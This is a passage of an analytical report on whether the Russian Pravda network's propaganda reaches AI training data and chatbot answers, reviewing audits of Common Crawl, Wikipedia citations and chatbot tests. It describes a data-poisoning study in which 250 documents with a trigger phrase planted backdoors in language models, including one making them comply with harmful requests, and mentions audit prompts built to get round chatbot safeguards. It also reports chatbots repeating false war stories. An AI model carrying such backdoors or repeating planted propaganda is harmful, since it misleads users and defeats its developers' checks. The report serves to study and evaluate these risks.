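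Pravda's operators have a simpler way to attract the crawler. They publish a sitemap, which lists the site's pages, and link to it in robots.txt, the file where a site sets its rules for crawlers. Common Crawl uses any sitemap announced there. In 2018, it took new addresses from the sitemaps of sites among its 60 million highest-ranking domains. A site probably needed some incoming links to qualify, but the threshold was so low that it would hardly have needed links from Wikipedia.

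### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

DFRLab's April 2026 audit found that Common Crawl's crawler finds Pravda pages. Common Crawl's archive held 37 articles from the English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap and suggests that Common Crawl had begun to rank the domain more highly. The network's move to a single domain could have raised its ranking by concentrating incoming links there.

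The audit didn't test whether Wikipedia links contributed. Researchers could compare Pravda pages that Wikipedia cites with uncited ones from the same dates, to see whether Common Crawl archived the cited pages more often. They would need to compare whole domains to detect an effect on rank.

Forty thousand pages is a small number for Common Crawl, which collects about 2 billion each month. Judging by CheckFirst's archive, it is also only a few percent of what the English-language site had published by then. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the material "will almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Whether it does depends on how much of the surviving text on a given subject comes from Pravda sites, not on the total size of Common Crawl, and DFRLab did not measure this share.

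A page can be in Common Crawl without a developer having trained a model on it. To look for signs of training, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that continues the text it is given and has not been tuned as a chatbot. The researchers entered the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model produced the rest. A model that continues a long, distinctive passage word for word has almost certainly been trained on a copy of it.

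The model reproduced a January 2023 article by RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost verbatim. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and DFRLab thinks this is probably why the model had memorised it. But Meta removes repeated addresses and near-identical documents before training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, so it should have removed most of those 17 copies. Other websites may have quoted the article at length, in versions different enough to avoid removal. The test doesn't show which copy the model learned from, and a model that can recite an RT article doesn't necessarily repeat its claims when asked about the laboratories.

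The researchers could not get the model to reproduce text from Reliable Russian News (RRN), a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab correctly concludes that being in the archive does not guarantee being in the training data. But the test doesn't show that Meta excluded RRN, because models memorise only a small part of their training text word for word. RRN's articles may have been in the data without leaving anything this method could detect.

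A website's design can also affect whether its text reaches a model. Many sites in Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms, load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive contains empty pages. The model did reproduce a Chinese state broadcaster's press release that Glassbridge sites had carried in ordinary HTML, but press releases usually appear on many websites, so it may have learned the text elsewhere.

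The test could show very little about the Pravda network itself because the model's training data ends in December 2023. The network published most of its articles after that, and Common Crawl didn't begin to archive the English-language site in quantity until almost a year later. DFRLab acknowledges this limit but declares in the same article that "LLM training data has already been compromised." The audit shows that Pravda's text is available to developers, but not that any model has learned from it.

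### Are 250 documents enough?

DFRLab supports its warning with an October 2025 study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The behaviour in the experiment was much narrower than DFRLab's description of it. DFRLab describes the study as showing that 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of even very large models, which would make 40,000 Pravda pages alarming.

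Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random words or parts of words. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase while writing normally without it.

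Surprisingly, the number did not rise with the size of the model. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' data. In further experiments, the researchers taught models to respond to a trigger by switching from English to German, or by complying with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. These are all backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the trigger is present.

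A false belief about a war differs from a response to a trigger phrase because other documents contradict it. Clean text presumably doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to teach the model a different response. There is a great deal of accurate reporting on the war in Ukraine, however, and a larger dataset will normally contain more of it. The study therefore doesn't show how many Pravda articles it would take to change a model's account of the war. The comparison is closer for a claim that almost nobody else has written about, such as the invented losses in the example above, but Souly and colleagues did not test factual claims.

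The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They say that more complex behaviours may require more data. When they continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened. This seems to conflict with DFRLab's statement that a full retrain is the only remedy once harmful content is in a model's weights.

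Souly and colleagues, in their review of earlier research, cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, equivalent to about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a large public training dataset. The estimate is for an attacker who deliberately changes the articles themselves, and the links counted in March 2025 are not evidence that anyone has tried this.

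### Filtering the data before training

Developers can remove known propaganda sites from a model's training data before training, as DFRLab recommends. The Latvian company Tilde did something similar for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages, using blacklists to exclude domains banned in the EU for spreading propaganda and disinformation. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) cites the March 2025 report on Wikipedia and Community Notes as evidence that Russian propaganda pollutes the web.

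They do not name any Pravda sites, so it is unclear whether the blacklists included them. Official bans may well have missed the network, since EU readers could still open its sites in 2026. A developer who wanted to remove this network would do better to start with CheckFirst's list of Pravda domains.

Bergmanis and colleagues found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text that the blacklists had missed, so they sorted the text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. It must also have removed honest writing on the same subjects, including any independent Russian journalism about the war. Because the topic filter applied only to Russian, it would have missed a Pravda article in Latvian or English. The benchmarks they report test grammar, reading comprehension and general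 knowledge, so the results don't show whether the filtering changed what the model writes about Ukraine.

Blocking web addresses also doesn't remove Pravda claims from Wikipedia articles, because the filter checks Wikipedia's address. Developers would need to keep the references long enough to check them against a blacklist, then drop or review the sentences that depend on a listed site. This became easier in May 2026, when Wikimedia Enterprise's free dataset began including machine-readable references and scores meant to flag risky sourcing. The free version covers only English and French, which together had about 8 percent of the Pravda links found in March 2025. For Russian and Ukrainian, developers would have to use the company's separate download service.

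## Do chatbots repeat Pravda content?

Outsiders can't inspect the training data behind ChatGPT or Gemini, but since March 2025 several groups have questioned chatbots and checked their answers. Their headline figures range from 5 to 33 percent, partly because some groups counted false stories and others counted links to Russian websites. Nearly all tested chatbots that could search the web, so the results mostly concern retrieval rather than training.

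### The first tests

In March 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst got ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to display Pravda material so they could check whether the chatbots would warn users about it. None did, even though some of the sources the chatbots displayed were reports exposing the network. Gemini also repeated an unverified claim that EU leaders had rejected a plan for military aid to Ukraine. The researchers don't say in the study how many questions they asked or how often Pravda material appeared.

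Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025) describes tests that four Nordic fact-checking organisations ran in April 2025. They first asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for recent news from the Pravda site for each country. All three supplied headlines and links, and only ChatGPT sometimes warned that the site was pro-Russian. ChatGPT refused to link to the network's older addresses but did link to newer ones, which suggests that someone had blocked a list of domains and not kept it up to date.

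The fact-checkers then turned twelve Russian narratives into questions and put them to chatbots in Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. They give no overall rate, but the chatbots identified the propaganda in most answers, even with a question as loaded as "Why did Ukraine start the war against Russia?"

The worst failure concerned a claim by Russian sources that a Danish F-16 instructor had died in a missile strike on an aviation school in Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's defence minister had denied the story. Asked in Danish whether a Dane had died there, Copilot answered "yes" and gave the Danish Pravda site as its only source. It also answered "yes" in Swedish, but cited a Romanian news site that had relied on anonymous X accounts.

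A chatbot can cite Pravda and still answer accurately. When the fact-checkers asked ChatGPT why a boy had walked from Finland to Russia, which really happened, it cited Pravda articles in three of the four languages, but its account matched Finnish reporting. A month later, its Danish answer was closer to the Russian version, in which the boy was unhappy with living conditions in Finland.

### NewsGuard's 33 percent

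NewsGuard published a larger audit in March 2025. Its analysts chose 15 false stories that Pravda sites had carried and tested ten chatbots on them: ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Meta AI, Perplexity, Mistral's le Chat, Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant. They used three kinds of prompt for each story: a neutral question about the claim ("innocent"), a question that assumed the claim was true ("leading"), and a request meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation ("malign"), sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

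Of the 450 answers, about 151 repeated the false story, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither. The first group is the widely quoted 33 percent, and it includes answers that repeated a story but urged caution. NewsGuard didn't break the figure down by type of prompt, so we can't tell how often the chatbots misled someone who simply asked whether a story was true.

The 33 percent also counts answers that repeated a story from any source, not just Pravda. Only 56 answers, or 12 percent, linked to a Pravda article, and some of those debunked the story. At least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a story had no Pravda link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, so a missing link doesn't rule out Pravda's influence. But many of these stories were available elsewhere. In July 2024, before it audited chatbots on Pravda stories specifically, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated stories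 from Storm-1516, a Russian operation, 32 percent of the time and cited fake American local newspapers among their sources.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells reliability data to AI companies. Four days after publishing the audit, NewsGuard (2025) launched FAILSafe, a service that supplies AI developers with lists of false stories and the sites that spread them. NewsGuard did not publish the full set of prompts and answers, and its commercial interest is a good reason to want them, though it doesn't make the audit wrong.

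### A much lower figure

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested NewsGuard's explanation. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned well-known false claims that major media had debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites. The researchers ran every prompt four times on each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers.

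Only 21 answers (5 percent) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support the claim. Of the other 30, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation outlets, while the rest treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

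The chatbots differed widely, which the averages don't show. Gemini confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5 percent of its answers in both cities, or 14 of the 21 answers that did so. Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations. With 104 answers per chatbot, it must have cited the network in roughly three out of ten.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or a coding scheme. This is largely fair, although NewsGuard did publish short definitions of its three categories. They also criticise it for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, which applies mainly to the malign prompts. Their third criticism, that NewsGuard mixed up repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation, is less convincing, because under NewsGuard's rules an answer that identifies a claim as misinformation counts as a debunk. However,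 the rules put hedged and confident repetitions in the same category, which makes the total hard to interpret.

The two studies' results are closer on citations than on repetition. Of the 160 answers to the five prompts taken from NewsGuard, 14 (about 9 percent) cited Pravda, compared with 12 percent in NewsGuard's audit.

### Grooming or data voids?

All 34 Pravda citations came from the prompts about narrow claims, including 20 from the five prompts modelled on Pravda stories. The three prompts about well-known claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful LLM grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts. They instead attribute the pattern to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published so little that unreliable pages dominate search results.

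The evidence for this is limited, even with 416 answers. The researchers used only English prompts and collected all the answers in one day. When they repeated a prompt, three of the four chatbots gave an answer with a different classification only 3 or 4 percent of the time, so the repetitions added little information. The finding that chatbots didn't cite Pravda on well-known subjects is based on only three questions. Copilot produced nearly all the citations, so the pattern may partly reflect how one company's search tool selected its sources. The researchers call the study preliminary.

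The prediction also has a problem. We wouldn't expect a campaign that flooded the web with propaganda to influence chatbots' answers equally on every subject. A Pravda page about the massacre in Bucha has to compete with UN reports and years of journalism, whereas a page about an obscure laboratory in Armenia may have no competition. A successful campaign would therefore produce much the same pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found.

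Propagandists can also create a data void. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of the supposed Danish instructor, whom Russian media named as Jepp Hansen. Before the hoax, the name was associated only with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to the United States. Journalists had no reason to write about a pilot who did not exist, so at first the only pages about him were false. You.com's assistant and Meta AI both repeated the story.

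Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could exploit data voids, but they doubt that this one does. They would expect such a campaign to concentrate on niche stories, whereas Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. This is a reasonable argument against deliberate targeting, but a network that copies everything into dozens of languages will fill many data voids even without targeting them.

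The two explanations can both be true. A data void explains why a chatbot picked up a page, while grooming is a claim about why someone published it. Counting citations can help answer the first question but not the second, so the study's data don't fully support the conclusion in its subtitle that the references reflect "information gaps, not manipulation".

People on the other side of the debate describe much the same pattern. Sophia Freuden of the American Sunlight Project told the Nordic fact-checkers that chatbots answered her well about Bucha but were far more likely to cite Pravda on niche topics, such as missile strikes on the city of Sumy. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, also blames data voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, which calls AI models "unintentional collaborators" of the worst spreaders of false news. According to NPR's *We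 tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools are inaccurate more often when questionable sources abound (which flooding makes more likely) and reliable ones are scarce (a data void).

It is less clear how much the Pravda copies contribute. Sadeghi, who works for NewsGuard, reports that some chatbots in its May 2025 audit had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian false claims, citing other propaganda sites instead. Sadeghi takes this as evidence that a story that has saturated the web is almost impossible to keep out of chatbots' answers. The audit result also suggests that the chatbots didn't need the Pravda copies to find these stories.

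### The effect of wording and language

The way a user phrases a question affects which sources a chatbot cites. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD study, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek V3.2 on five subjects related to the war in Ukraine. Each subject had a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. On refugees, for instance, the neutral question asked how European states support Ukrainians, while the malicious one asked for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Asking each chatbot all 15 questions in five languages produced 300 answers.

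Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18 percent of the chatbots' answers. The rate was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for malicious ones. The category included state media, official bodies, sites tied to Russian intelligence and sites used in covert operations. A user who asks for evidence of Ukrainian crimes is likely to get pages that allege them, and Russian outlets publish many such pages. The study counted sources but did not assess whether the answers were false, so an answer that quoted the Russian foreign ministry to explain Moscow's position would also count.

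Only two of the links in the study led to Pravda sites. The chatbots may have got better at avoiding the network by the autumn of 2025, but the study also left out Copilot, which had produced nearly all the Pravda citations in April. Its questions were also broad, and Alyukov and colleagues had found no Pravda citations in response to their three broad prompts.

Maristany de las Casas found only small differences between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which all have large news media. Smaller languages may be more exposed. For Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), journalists asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude four questions about the Baltic states, in Latvian and in Russian. Grok listed 25 propaganda sources, mostly in reply to the Russian questions, and Gemini listed none.

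Grok and Claude together listed five Pravda articles, all in reply to questions in Latvian, while the answers in Russian drew on outlets such as TASS, RIA Novosti and Izvestia. A chatbot searching in Russian can find the original articles, so translated copies may be more useful to it in languages with fewer originals. Forty answers are too few to establish this, but it would be worth testing with a larger sample.

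Language can also matter when a chatbot doesn't search the web. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One was Google's Gemma 3, and the others were adaptations of it: the Ukrainian-oriented Lapa, the Russian-oriented Saiga, and MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute built for Ukrainian. They gave each model ten disputes, such as whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, and asked it to divide 100 percent between the factual position and the Russian narrative.

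When given detailed analytical prompts in Russian, Lapa gave the factual position an average of 50.5 percent, compared with 70 percent for Gemma and 78 percent for Saiga. On whether Ukraine has a Nazi regime that needs "denazification", Lapa gave the factual position 30 percent and Saiga gave it 95 percent. The authors suggest that Saiga's training text contained more political writing that rebuts these claims, but they did not examine that text.

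The percentages are a crude measure. When Kamińska and Klynina asked Gemma in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, its answer described the evidence for this as much stronger but gave it only 35 percent. With a shorter, conversational prompt, the figure was 75 percent. The researchers did not study Pravda pages or finished chatbots, but their experiment matters for interpreting audits because the language or format of a question can move a model's answer towards the Russian position, even with no new propaganda in its training data or search results.

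### How 33, 18, 8 and 5 percent fit together

A single set of answers could produce all four figures. Suppose researchers collect 100 answers to questions about false stories. Five confirm a story outright, 28 repeat it with a caveat, and 67 debunk it or decline to answer. Eight of the 100 link to a Pravda site, and ten others link to another Russian state source such as RT. Some of these links appear in answers that debunk the story.

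| Audit | What it counted | Answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Repeats the false story, with or without a caveat | 33 |
| Maristany de las Casas | Cites any Russian state-attributed source | 18 |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Cites a Pravda site | 8 |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Confirms the false story | 5 |

The example assumes that Alyukov and colleagues would not have counted the 28 hedged answers as support, which seems likely because they tested whether the chatbot "confirmed" the claim. The actual studies also asked different questions. NewsGuard designed a third of its prompts to elicit misinformation, and many of ISD's questions did not involve a false story.

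None of the four figures measures how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda. The researchers chose their questions because Russian outlets had written about the subjects, and few people ask a chatbot, for example, whether the Azov battalion burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

### What the 2026 audits add

Newer models have replaced ChatGPT-4o, Grok-2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and the other models named in the 2025 audits. The two main audits from the summer of 2026 reached rather different conclusions, probably in part because they tested different models.

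*GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The foundation has no known role in running the Pravda network. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products, and questioned five models about them in English, French and German.

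In July, Nilsson-Julien reported in the Euronews article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6 percent of answers endorsed the foundation's claims or presented them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, puts the total at 3,000 answers and blames manipulated search results rather than training data.

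The five models were GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.20 and a version of Claude that Euronews does not name. Miller calls them "frontier" models, but GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2 are small by design, and Alyukov and colleagues had already tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it had retired its model, which had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished between raw models, whose users control the prompts and settings, and its finished product Vibe Work, which has built-in reasoning and checks the context.

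These are good reasons not to apply the 16.6 percent figure to the chatbots most people use. But businesses build their own products on raw models, and their customers may not get the safeguards Mistral describes.

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

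NewsGuard's March 2025 audit had found that only 48 percent of answers debunked the false claim. Chatbots may well have improved since, but the two figures don't show by how much, because the new test used fewer chatbots, different stories and no malign prompts. The new test was also stricter in one respect, because it counted any partly wrong answer as a failure to debunk.

Unlike the earlier audits, the test also compared chatbots with ordinary search. NPR checked how often the only relevant results on a search engine's first page repeated the false story, and how often chatbots failed to challenge it in any way. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories. A Google spokesperson objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

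NPR checked the cited links against several databases of state-aligned sites, including one from CheckFirst, but did not report a separate figure for Pravda. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. These sources may have caused the failures, or those questions may have been harder because little else had been written about their topics.

### Did any answer come from a Wikipedia citation or a Community Note?

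None of these audits traced a chatbot's answer to a Wikipedia article that cites a Pravda page, or to a Community Note.

When Re:Baltica's journalists asked ChatGPT in Latvian about the occupation of the Baltic states, it clearly stated that the states had been occupied. But it used a Wikipedia article containing Kremlin claims, including that the "occupation theory" serves to justify discrimination against Russian speakers. Re:Baltica says someone had inserted false statements into the article, some of them from web pages that no longer exist. It doesn't name the article or say that any of those pages belonged to the Pravda network, and the Wikipedia passage may have been describing Russia's position rather than endorsing it.

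ISD found a case of citation laundering that didn't involve Wikipedia. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's copy of an English-language RT article alongside verified sources.

Researchers could use CheckFirst's published list of links to test whether chatbots pick up Pravda claims through Wikipedia. They would choose false sentences that rely on a Pravda reference, ask several chatbots about them, and record whether the answers repeated the claim and cited the Wikipedia article. If an editor then removed the sentence, the researchers could ask again and see whether the answers changed.
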